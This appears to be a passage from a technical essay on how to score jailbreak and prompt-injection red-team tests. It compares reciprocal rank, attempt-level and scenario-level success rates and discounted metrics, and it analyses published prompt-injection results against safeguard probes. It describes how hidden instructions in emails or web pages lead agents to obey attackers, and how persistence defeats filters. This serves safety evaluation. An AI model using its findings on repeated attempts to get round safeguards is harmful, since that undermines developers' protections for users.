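A best-of-N search stops at the first hit because the tester programmed it to, which saves money. This isn't evidence that attackers stop there. Someone who finds a working prompt has good reason to reuse it if more output is worth having, and can also share it. Stopping at the first hit also prevents the tester from checking the premise, because lists A and B are identical after one attempt.

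The premise also covers only a single attacker. Even if each person stops after their first success, the next person starts a new search. If a thousand people make one attempt each, a model that fails 10% of the time gives about 100 harmful answers, and one that fails 90% of the time gives about 900.

All three premises are plausible for a narrow but serious group of harms, where the attacker wants one dangerous piece of information or code, can test it, and needs it only once. For those harms, calling B ten times worse than A would be misleading. The first premise is false for fraud and harassment, because the damage grows with the number of messages. The second is often false for complex technical help, where later hits give an inexpert attacker more chances to find something usable.

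### The dispute over averaging

Even for a tester who cares only about the first hit, averaging reciprocal ranks is disputed. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, put MRR first on a list of ten things that information retrieval researchers should not do. Adapted to jailbreak search, Fuhr's example compares two attacks on the same three requests. One breaks them at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the other breaks each at rank 2. The second attack gets its first hit sooner on average (rank 2 versus 2.33), but the first has the higher MRR (0.58 versus 0.50).

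Fuhr objects to averaging reciprocal ranks because of how the scores are spaced. The score falls by 0.5 when the first hit moves from rank 1 to rank 2, the same as the difference between a first hit at rank 2 and no hit at all. Fuhr concludes that reciprocal rank is an ordinal scale, which means it puts lists in order but the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning. On this view, an average needs at least an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where a five-degree difference means the same thing at any temperature. Fuhr recommends averaging the ranks themselves, but that requires inventing a rank for requests that never break, which was also the problem at TREC-5.

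Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, give the objection a more formal basis. They call a comparison "meaningful" if it stays true under every permissible change of scale. For example, if Paris has a lower average temperature than Rome in Celsius, it also has a lower one in Fahrenheit. For an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is permissible. The comparison in Fuhr's example is not meaningful in this sense, because replacing 1/R with −R keeps every pair of lists in the same order but reverses the comparison of the averages.

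They propose to replace each score with its position among the possible scores, so that the steps between scores are equal. For reciprocal rank with a budget of ten, a first hit at rank 1 is worth 1, one at rank 2 is worth 0.9, and so on down to 0 for a failure. This is the 11 − R credit that Talokar and colleagues use for jailbreaks, divided by ten. In Fuhr's example, it puts the second attack ahead, 0.90 to 0.87.

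Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends averaging reciprocal ranks with an analogy. The ranks of university professors are ordinal, so they can't be averaged, but each rank has a salary, and a university can calculate the average salary even if the steps between the ranks are unequal. Moffat then imagines a search company whose users want one correct result and would pay 1 cent for a list that has it in first place, half a cent for second, a third of a cent for third and a quarter for fourth. Ten searches bring in 6.75 cents, and the MRR is the average payment of 0.675 cents per search, which is an ordinary average of amounts of money.

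Moffat adds that treating every step in rank as equal also needs to be justified, since few users would mind a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as much as a drop from rank 1 to rank 2. He reports that Sakai, who takes the same side, questioned why the two half-point losses in Fuhr's example could never match what users feel.

Ferrante and colleagues answered that having a good reason to choose certain numbers doesn't make them an interval scale, which they define as requiring equal spacing. By that standard, the average salary isn't legitimate either. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, replied that only the marks on the ruler need equal spacing, not the things being measured. Salaries, for example, can fall anywhere on a scale of dollars. Moffat also recounts that the organisers of a 2023 European conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines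 that objected to averaging reciprocal rank.

Moffat's argument about averaging in general is more convincing than Fuhr's, since a rule that forbids averaging salaries is too strict to be useful. But Fuhr's example shows that the choice of spacing can decide which attack wins. Moffat accepts that researchers have to justify this choice, and considers a score legitimate if they can argue that it matches how people use the list. Moffat also calls reciprocal rank "a relatively blunt instrument" and prefers a score that uses later items to break ties.

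### What a safety tester has to defend

In red-teaming, the "user" of the list is usually an attacker, so a tester who reports MRR should say what kind of attacker they have in mind and explain why a success on the fourth attempt counts a quarter as much as one on the first. One possible explanation is Carterette's model of random patience, which turns the score into a probability that a tester can average without scale problems. However, the model's attackers are too impatient to represent anyone who automates the search.

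The tester also has to justify the ties by arguing that, for the harm in question, ten harmful answers are no worse than one. That argument requires the three premises about the attacker. Moffat wants researchers to choose and justify the score when they design the experiment, which is especially important here because the choice can reverse the result.

A tester can check whether the spacing matters by plotting ASR@n for every n up to the budget. If one model's curve is never below the other's, any score that depends only on the first hit, and never gives a later success more credit than an earlier one, will put the models in the same order or tie them, because its average, like MRR, is a weighted sum of the ASR values with no negative weights. In Fuhr's example the curves cross. The first attack leads by 33% to 0% after one attempt and trails by 67% to 100% after two, so the winner depends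 on how much weight the tester gives to each budget. The curves cannot separate A from B, however, because both reach 100% on the first attempt.

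## Test results where first-success and total-count figures disagree

Some developers publish both how many attempts succeeded and how many test scenarios broke at least once, so readers can compare the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives both figures for prompt injection. (A system card is the document of safety and capability tests that a developer publishes with a new model.)

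In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. Here, a hit means the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, and scenarios take the place of harmful requests. For coding and computer use, Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser tests allowed ten attempts per scenario.

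Anthropic doesn't report reciprocal rank. Its scenario-level rate is a first-success figure, though, because hits after the first don't change it. These are some of the June results, all with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) switched on:

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
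| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 12.0% → 6.21% | 6 → 9 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, browser | 29.7% → 6.5% | 71 → 25 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |

### Three fewer hits in three more scenarios

The first row, where the safeguards seem to help by one measure and hurt by the other, is based on very few hits. Forty scenarios with 200 attempts each make 8,000 attempts, so the rates correspond to 36 hits without safeguards and 33 with them.

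Anthropic attributes the rise from 8 to 11 to scenarios that went from no hits in 200 attempts to one hit. It also ran a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the "with" and "without" results within each scenario and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. The p-value was about 0.45, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. A test on the broken-or-not labels would give this value if five scenarios became broken and two stopped being broken.

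A scenario that breaks on one attempt in 200, on average, has a 63% chance of producing at least one hit in 200 attempts. If a tester runs the 200 attempts twice on an unchanged model, there is a 46% chance that the scenario will count as broken in one run but not the other. A handful of such scenarios is enough to change the number counted as broken by three.

The computer-use results show the same pattern, with larger changes in the attempt-level rate. Anthropic made six comparisons across four models, testing two of them both with and without thinking. The safeguards lowered the attempt-level rate in all six, while the number of broken scenarios rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The largest rise was for Sonnet 4.6 with thinking, from 6 scenarios to 9, while its hits fell by almost half. Even if no scenario went from broken to unbroken, the permutation test would give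 a p-value of 0.25 for that rise, so these results don't establish that safeguards make more scenarios breakable.

The attempt-level rate can also mislead when there are only 14 scenarios, because a single scenario that fails every time adds 7.14 percentage points. That equals the entire rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Seven scenarios broke, so one scenario could account for at most 194 of the 200 hits. If it did, fixing that scenario would cut the rate from 7.14% to about 0.2% but leave the other six breakable.

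In the browser tests, the safeguards reduced both measures, but by different amounts. Mythos 5's attempt-level rate fell by a factor of 4.6, and its number of broken scenarios fell by a factor of 2.8. Repeated attempts explain much of this difference. If a safeguard lowers the chance of a hit in one scenario from 50% to 10%, it removes four-fifths of the hits, but ten attempts will still produce at least one hit 65% of the time. Anthropic then developed stronger browser safeguards, and no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, so both measures were zero, at least over ten attempts.

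### Calculating reciprocal rank from the published figures

Anthropic still reports both figures in later cards, including the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Together, the two figures limit what the mean reciprocal rank could have been.

If a scenario has k hits in M attempts and the attempts are in random order, the chance of each first-hit rank follows from the counting formula for tied lists. Multiplying each chance by the reciprocal of the rank and adding up gives

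$$E[\mathrm{RR}] = \frac{k}{M-k+1}\,\bigl(H_M - H_{k-1}\bigr)$$

where H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is 0. For ten attempts this gives 0.29 with one hit and 0.95 with nine, the averages for lists A and C after shuffling.

The attempt-level rate gives the total number of hits, and the scenario-level rate gives the number of scenarios with at least one hit. The cards' tables don't show how the hits are divided among those scenarios. If the attempts are in random order, the MRR is highest when the hits are divided evenly and lowest when a few scenarios have as many as possible and the rest have one each. Random order is a reasonable approximation for Shade because Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier models and then runs it unchanged on the new ones.

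| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Expected MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, coding, no safeguards (June) | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| Mythos 5, coding, with safeguards (June) | 0.41% | 11 of 40 | 0.014 to 0.018 |
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards (July) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0.048 to 0.056 |
| Sonnet 5, browser, no safeguards (July) | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0.023 to 0.024 |
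| Opus 5, computer use, no probes (September) | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.0069 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use, no probes (September) | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.0042 |

For Mythos 5 the two ranges almost coincide, so MRR wouldn't have settled whether the coding safeguards helped.

The July browser results better illustrate what each figure leaves out. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 broke in nearly the same number of scenarios, 11 and 9, but Opus 5 had about 48 hits and Sonnet 5 had 12. In the scenarios where each model broke, Opus 5 obeyed the attacker on about 43% of attempts, compared with 13% for Sonnet 5. A reader who saw only the scenario counts would think the models were about equally robust, while one who saw only the attempt-level rates would think Opus 5 had four times as many weak spots. Opus 5's MRR is a little over twice Sonnet 5's, which falls between the two comparisons and shows neither difference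 clearly.

The last two rows of the table have exact values because the hits can be divided among scenarios in only one way. Opus 5 had five hits, all in one scenario, and Fable 5.1 had one hit in each of two scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore did worse by number of scenarios broken, while Opus 5 did worse by hits and by MRR. Anthropic treats the difference in attempt-level rates as indistinguishable from noise, and the same caution applies to any ranking based on these seven hits.

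### A stronger attacker that breaks nearly every scenario

The September card also has results from a new version of Shade for coding, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These results show a large disagreement that chance can't explain. The safeguards in this test are probes, which are filters that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. All four models had thinking switched on.

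| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Broken scenarios, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 182 of every 200 attempts without probes and about 36 of every 200 with them. The scenario-level rate was 100% in both cases, so reporting only that rate would suggest that the probes did nothing. The attempt-level rate shows an 80% reduction, but readers given only that figure might not realise that a persistent attacker could still succeed in every scenario.

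Each reading is correct for a different attacker. The probes greatly reduce the danger from someone who plants one malicious web page and hopes an agent reads it, but they do much less against someone who can make 200 attempts at the same target unnoticed. Anthropic considers the second case unrealistic, because real attackers don't usually know the target system in advance and repeated attempts make detection more likely. It regards the new attacker as a stress test.

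MRR would have shown the improvement. For Opus 5 it must lie between 0.91 and 0.95 without probes and between 0.20 and 0.38 with them. MRR ignores later hits, as the scenario-level rate does, but it behaves more like the attempt-level rate here because half of its weight is on the first attempt.

The scenario-level rate also separates the models poorly in this test. Without probes, Fable 5.1 broke in 38 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 36, but the attacker succeeded on 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 19% against Sonnet 5.

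The September results for "Fable 5.1" include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's cybersecurity filters blocks a request, the system can pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. These tests were the first to include this fallback. About 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes came from Opus 4.8. This doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other requests, because the filter determined which ones it answered. The combined rate is the relevant one for users, who use the combined system, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8.

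The fallback also makes it risky to compare cards. In July, Anthropic reported that the older Shade attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, the same attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against the same model and broke 27 scenarios. But Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response in the later test, so neither increase is evidence that Opus 5 itself had become weaker.

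### Success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

A third way of reporting gives the success rate for several numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark does this with 19 prompt-injection scenarios and attacks that human red-teamers had used successfully on more than one model. In the June card, Anthropic charts the results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The chance of success on one attempt was 0.1% for Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

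So three models that have the same published figure after one attempt differ by a factor of two after a hundred. Rounding could explain this. A per-attempt chance of 0.05% rounds up to 0.1% and gives 4.9% over 100 independent attempts, while a chance of exactly 0.1% gives 9.5%, so the models may also differ twofold on a single attempt. Alternatively, they may have the same average chance of a hit, with the hits on Mythos 5 confined to fewer scenarios. The published figures fit both explanations, but hit counts for each scenario would distinguish them.

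MRR would be less than 0.01 for all three models. If the order of attempts is random, the success rate after n attempts can't be more than n times the rate after one, so the early values, which MRR weights heavily, stay very small. Any difference between the models would show only from the third decimal place.

An older model shows the opposite problem, in which extrapolating from one attempt overstates the risk over a long search. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a Gray Swan benchmark found success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every case had a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 attempts means that many cases had a much lower chance than 4.7% per attempt. The MRR over 100 attempts must have been between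 0.08 and 0.15.

Anthropic later dropped Agent Red Teaming because its models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The replacement, also run by Gray Swan, gives results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In September Anthropic reported 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 does better at all three budgets, and its MRR is at most about 0.004, while the lowest possible value for Opus 5 is about 0.008. With a lead this consistent, the choice of first-success score matters little.

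### How the number of attempts changes the two figures

The two figures can also move apart when the model and the prompts stay the same and only the number of attempts changes. Take a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts on one model. On each attempt, 50 of the prompts have a 50% chance of producing a hit, 200 have a 1% chance, and the other 750 never produce one. If the attempts are independent, the tester should expect about this many prompts with at least one hit:

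| Chance of a hit per attempt | Number of prompts | Prompts with a hit in 5 attempts | Prompts with a hit in 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| 1% | 200 | 10 | 156 |
| 0% | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 58 | 206 |

The expected attempt-level rate is 2.7% in both cases, because extra attempts make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The number of failing prompts more than triples, even though the model is just as safe. That number can only grow as a run gets longer, because each new attempt gives a rare failure another chance to appear. For the same reason, Anthropic's browser counts, which come from ten attempts per scenario, aren't directly comparable with its coding counts, which come from 200.

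A quarter of the prompts can produce a hit, which the 2.7% rate alone doesn't show. Just 50 of those prompts account for about 93% of the hits, and the count of 206 doesn't show that concentration.

The expected MRR rises only from about 0.039 with 5 attempts to about 0.044 with 150, so finding nearly 150 more prompts that can fail would barely change it.

Testers can choose prompts for deeper testing by trying every prompt a few times and spending the remaining budget on those with the most hits. This works well for prompts that fail often, but it misses most of those that fail rarely. In the example, after five attempts each, about 190 of the 200 prompts with a 1% chance would have no hits, so they would rank level with the 750 that never fail. Further testing of only the prompts that have already failed would measure their failure rates more precisely without finding the others.

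## Scores that use every harmful completion in the list

Once a judge has labelled every completion in a list, the tester can use a score that depends on all the hits. Search-engine researchers have several such scores, which differ on the three ten-attempt lists that reciprocal rank handles badly: A, with one hit at rank 1; B, with ten hits; and C, with hits at ranks 2 to 10.

### Precision at N

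Precision at N is the number of hits in the first N places divided by N. With N = 10, it is 0.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. In a red-team list, precision at N is the same as the attempt-level rate.

Moffat describes the user this score matches as someone who examines exactly the first N results, whatever they contain. The red-team equivalent is an attacker who makes ten attempts and keeps every harmful completion. The order of the completions doesn't matter to this attacker or affect the score.

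### Giving less credit further down

Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, adds up the hits but gives each one less credit the further down it comes:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{h_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here h_r is 1 if the completion at rank r is a hit and 0 if it isn't, though graded labels allow other values. A hit adds 1 to the score at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. A therefore scores 1.00. B gets the values for all ten ranks, which add up to 4.54, and C gets all but the first, for 3.54.

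*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) derives DCG from assumptions about a person scrolling through a feed. The chance that the person sees an item depends only on its rank, an item has value only if the person sees it, and the items don't affect one another's value. The expected total value is then the sum of each item's value times its chance of being seen. So DCG is the expected number of hits a person sees if a share 1/log₂(r+1) of people get as far as rank r.

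That share falls slowly, and about 15% of these readers would reach the hundredth completion, compared with 1% under the weights in reciprocal rank. Jeunen and colleagues doubt that the logarithm describes how people view lists in real products, and they use scrolling data to estimate the chance that a user views each item.

Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, proposed a score with a more explicit reader. This person always looks at the first item and, after each item, goes on to the next with a fixed probability φ, the "persistence". The score is

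$$\mathrm{RBP} = (1-\varphi)\sum_{r=1}^{N} \varphi^{\,r-1} h_r$$

The sum is the expected number of hits the reader sees. The reader looks at 1/(1 − φ) items on average, so multiplying by 1 − φ gives the expected number of hits per item examined.

With φ = 0.9 the reader looks at ten items on average, and the scores are 0.10 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C. B scores below 1, although all its completions are harmful, because the reader has a 35% chance of wanting to continue past the tenth item, where the list ends. More attempts could raise the scores to at most 0.45 for A, 1 for B and 0.90 for C, so A would stay below C whatever the results.

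In red-teaming, φ can represent the chance that the operator lets the attacker continue after each attempt. If the operator has a 10% chance of closing the account each time, φ is 0.9, and the attacker expects to collect 1 harmful answer from list A, 6.5 from B and 5.5 from C. But the ranking of A and C depends on φ. At φ = 0.5, where the reader looks at two items on average, A scores 0.500 and C scores 0.499, and A's lead grows as φ gets smaller. A tester who reports rank-biased precision therefore has to say which φ they used and why.

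### How dividing by the number of hits hides them

DCG has an inconvenient range because its maximum grows with the number of attempts. A list full of hits scores 4.54 after ten attempts and 20.9 after a hundred. Researchers usually rescale it to a maximum of 1, but the standard method removes most of the information about the number of hits.

Normalised DCG, or nDCG, divides a list's DCG by the DCG it would have if all its hits came first. C has a DCG of 3.54. With its nine hits at ranks 1 to 9, it would have 4.25, the highest possible for nine hits, so its nDCG is 3.54/4.25, or 0.83. A and B already have their hits first, so both have an nDCG of 1 (1.00/1.00 for A and 4.54/4.54 for B).

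Average precision divides by the number of hits more directly. At each hit, the tester works out what share of the completions so far were hits, then averages those shares over the hits. In C the share is 1/2 at rank 2, 2/3 at rank 3, and so on up to 9/10 at rank 10. The nine shares add up to 7.07, so their average is 0.79. A has one share and B has ten, all equal to 1, so both lists score 1. The matching reader could be someone who picks one of the hits at random and reads from the top until they reach it. The score is the average share of their reading that was harmful.

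| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| DCG | 1.00 | 4.54 | 3.54 |
| Rank-biased precision, φ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| nDCG | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

The two normalised scores use every hit in the list, but they still tie A with B and put C below both, as reciprocal rank does.

Average precision and nDCG can fall even when a model produces more harmful completions. If A's tenth completion had also been harmful, its average precision would drop from 1 to 0.6 and its nDCG from 1 to 0.79, because the second hit came later than it could have. A developer reading only those figures would think the model had become safer. Adding 90 harmless completions to the end of A cuts the attempt-level rate from 10% to 1% but leaves both normalised scores at 1.

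Shuffling the lists helps somewhat. Averaged over every possible order, nDCG is 0.45 for A and 0.96 for C, so C at least scores as the worse result. But C's score is only about twice A's, even though C has nine times as many hits.

Search researchers can divide by the number of relevant documents without changing how search engines rank on any one query, because every engine in a test searches the same documents and so has the same divisor. In red-teaming, each model writes its own completions, so the divisor is that model's number of harmful completions, which is what the tester wanted to measure.

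Even in search, the order can change when researchers average over several queries. Jeunen and colleagues prove this with two recommendation systems and two situations. One system earns 1 in each situation, while the other earns 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The second system has the higher average, 1.25 to 1. After normalisation the first leads by 0.64 to 0.36, because the division shrinks the situation where there was more to gain. (Their table divides the second situation's scores by 3.5, although a one-item list could earn at most 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.70 and 0.50, so the reversal remains.)

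They also compared both scores with live data from a week-long test on a short-video platform with more than 40 million users. In all eight comparisons, covering two feeds, two kinds of user response and two ranking systems, their version of DCG rose and fell with the responses from day to day, while nDCG moved the opposite way. Only two of the eight negative correlations were statistically significant, and each correlation came from about a week of daily figures, so the result is only suggestive. Their explanation is that nDCG measures how far a list is from its own best order, not how much the list contained. Both scores agreed with the live results about which ranking system was better. That fits the argument about divisors, since nDCG is much safer for comparing two ways of sorting than for tracking an amount.

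Moffat also objects that a person reading search results can't know how many relevant documents exist. A red-team tester likewise can't know how many harmful completions a model could produce, and so has to divide by the number found, which grows with the budget. If a model produces a harmful completion on 10% of attempts, average precision over random orders falls from 0.29 with one harmful completion in ten attempts to 0.14 with ten in a hundred.

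If a list has no harmful completions, the score's denominator is zero. The tester can define the score as 0 or drop the request from the average. Dropping it would be a serious mistake, because a model that resisted 99 requests completely and gave one harmful answer to the hundredth, on the first attempt, would then have the maximum average of 1.

Dividing the DCG of every ten-attempt list by 4.54, whatever the list contains, puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A then scores 0.22, B scores 1 and C scores 0.78.

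### When position should count

Moffat gives two rules for judging one list at least as good as another. The first requires the list to be at least as good in every position. This rule doesn't depend on how anyone reads the list, and it is enough to place B above both A and C. The second treats a list as improved when an item swaps places with a less relevant one above it, which makes sense only if someone reads from the top.

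A list sorted for human review does have such a reader. Suppose two classifiers each sort the same 1,000 transcripts by suspected harm, and a reviewer has time for a few dozen. The reviewer won't reach a harmful transcript in 900th place, so position should count. Rank-biased precision suits this case because the tester can set φ from the number of transcripts that reviewers read. The normalised scores are also legitimate here, since both classifiers are sorting the same hits. If A and B were sorted lists, a score of 1 for each would correctly show that no harmless transcript was placed above a harmful one.

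Independent attempts have no natural reading order. Moffat tabulates all ten ways of placing two relevant items in a list of five. Precision at 5 is 0.4 for every one of them, while rank-biased precision with φ = 0.5 runs from 0.094 to 0.750. That eightfold range separates good rankings from poor ones when a search engine orders the list, but it is entirely luck when the list is five independent attempts on one request. DCG has the same problem. If a list of ten attempts has one hit and the order is random, its DCG averages 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.21 that is entirely noise from the ordering.

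The order of the completions can be informative in an adaptive search, but a discounted total gives the least weight to late harmful completions, so a plot of harmful completions against attempt number would show a late run of them more clearly.

For independent attempts, the better summary is the count of harmful completions with an interval around their rate. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a rate as too low if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of at least as many harmful completions as the tester saw, and as too high if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer.

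| List | Hits in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the chance of a hit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| B | 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| C | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% |

Ten attempts are enough to show that the model behind C fails more often than the model behind A, but not enough to separate B from C, which differ by a single hit. DCG puts B well ahead of C, at 4.54 to 3.54, because the hit missing from C is the one with the most credit. More attempts narrow the interval. Ten hits in a hundred attempts give the same 10% rate as list A, but with an interval of 4.9% to 17.6%, less than a third as wide.

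These intervals are for one request. Across many requests, hits tend to cluster because a few weak requests can account for most of them, so treating all the attempts as independent would make the interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample whole requests, with all their attempts, and measure how much the overall rate varies.

### Harmful results in health search

One branch of search evaluation already scores harmful results separately, over the whole list. The TREC Health Misinformation track ran from 2019 to 2022 and was called the Decision Track in its first year. NIST's *Overview* of the 2020 track lists two tasks, ordinary retrieval and a recall task, which was to find all the misinformation in the collection. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes them as mirror images, because ordinary retrieval meant ranking helpful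 documents above harmful ones, while the recall task meant finding every harmful document. The recall task resembles a red-team search that continues after its first hit.

Ordinary search scores give zero to both useless and dangerous pages. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, call incorrect health information "harmful and not merely non-relevant". One test question is whether to put ice on a burn. The reference answer is no, so a page that recommends ice counts as harmful. Assessors also rated each page's credibility, and the organisers ranked the most credible incorrect pages as the most harmful.

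The organisers rejected nDCG because it would not have counted the incorrect pages and because it needs a numerical value for each document. They had only preferences between documents, such as preferring a useless page to an incorrect one.

They used a measure called compatibility instead, which Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, define as a list's similarity to an ideal list. The calculation takes the top i items of both lists, counts how many they share and divides by i. It does this at every depth and then takes a weighted average:

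$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-\varphi)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \varphi^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|I_{1:i}\cap R_{1:i}|}{i}$$

I is the ideal list, R is the search engine's list, and φ is again the reader's persistence. When several items are equally good, the calculation uses the ideal order closest to the search engine's order. In the health track, each search engine got one score against a list of the most helpful documents and another against a list of the most harmful. A good engine scores high against the first list and low against the second.

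Jailbreak testers could apply the same formula to hits. If φ is 0.9 and the "ideal" harmful list consists of the hits in each list, A scores 0.26, B scores 0.86 and C scores 0.60. A can't get near 1 because its single harmful item fills only a tenth of the top ten, however early it appears. Compatibility therefore compares a list with an ideal while still reflecting the number of hits.

These are four of the automatic entries from 2021, which used only the question or the search terms:

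| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| mdt5 | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.034 |
| upv_fuse_4 | 0.104 | 0.120 | −0.016 |
| watgoog | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |

The mdt5 entry had the highest helpful score of any automatic entry, but it also returned more harmful material than the baseline, which the helpful column alone doesn't show. The last two entries have the same difference between helpful and harmful scores, although upv_fuse_4 found a fair amount of both kinds of document and watgoog found very little of either. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) makes this point about the run that scored 0.006. The following year's report, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, made the difference the primary measure but still published both scores.

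Red-team results also need separate scores for harm and helpfulness. A model that refuses everything produces neither harmful nor helpful completions, so a single score that subtracts harm from helpfulness could rank it equal to a model that produces many of each.

It would be wrong for jailbreak tests to copy the track's practice of leaving out topics for which assessors found no harmful documents. The organisers left out three of the 35 topics they assessed in 2021 and eight of 45 in 2022. That was reasonable, because search engines can't be compared on the harmful score when there is nothing harmful to find. In a jailbreak test, a request with no hits is a success for the model, and leaving it out would make the model look worse than it is.

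The health track's example supports scoring harm separately and over the whole list. However, the track discounts by position because people read search results from the top, and that reason does not apply when the attempts are independent.

### Comparing the scores

In this table, a score is comparable across budgets if its average stays about the same when N changes, assuming that attempts are independent and each has the same fixed chance of a hit.

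| Score | Changes with a second hit | Changes with order | Comparable across budgets | Requires judging the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | No | Yes | Roughly, if N is large | No, only up to the first hit |
| At least one hit in N attempts | No | No | No | No, only up to the first hit |
| Precision at N | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DCG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank-biased precision, φ = 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, above about 44 attempts | No, the first 44 attempts have 99% of the weight |
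| Average precision | Sometimes, and it can fall | Yes | No | Yes |
| nDCG | Sometimes, and it can fall | Yes | No | Yes |

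## Judge errors, severity and repeats in the count

All of these scores depend on the judge labeling completions correctly. Even a rare mistake matters in a long search, because every attempt gives the judge another chance to make it.

Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it labels 1% of harmless completions as harmful. A model that never produces anything harmful has a 1% chance of a false hit on each attempt, and the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This safe model would have the same expected ASR@100 and MRR as a model that produces harmful output on 1% of attempts and is judged without error.

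Suppose the model gives a harmful completion on 0.1% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of those completions (its detection rate). In 100,000 attempts, about 100 completions will be harmful, of which the judge flags 90, and 99,900 will be harmless, of which it flags 999. So 92% of the hits are false. If the attempts are independent, 92% of first hits are false too. On average, the search stops after 92 attempts, but the first harmful completion takes 1,000.

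The attempt-level rate is also far too high here, at 1.09% instead of 0.1%. But that error stays the same size however long the search runs, while ASR@N keeps rising until false hits make every request count as broken.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that false hits are common. People labelled 6,642 completions that an automatic judge had flagged, from five attack methods on four open-weight models, and rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false hits and the lowest afterwards.

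Their adjustment multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of hits that are genuine. That is reasonable if each broken request has only one hit, but a request with several hits is more likely to include a genuine one. At 22% precision with independent errors, the chance is 22% with one hit, 52% with three and 70% with five. The paper therefore recommends collecting several hits per request instead of stopping at the first. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the real gain will be smaller.

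The title comes from a further test, in which four other judges did little better than chance at sorting a balanced sample of these completions. But every completion in the sample had already convinced one judge, rightly or wrongly, so the sample included few of the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time on everything a search produces.

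### Correcting the hit count

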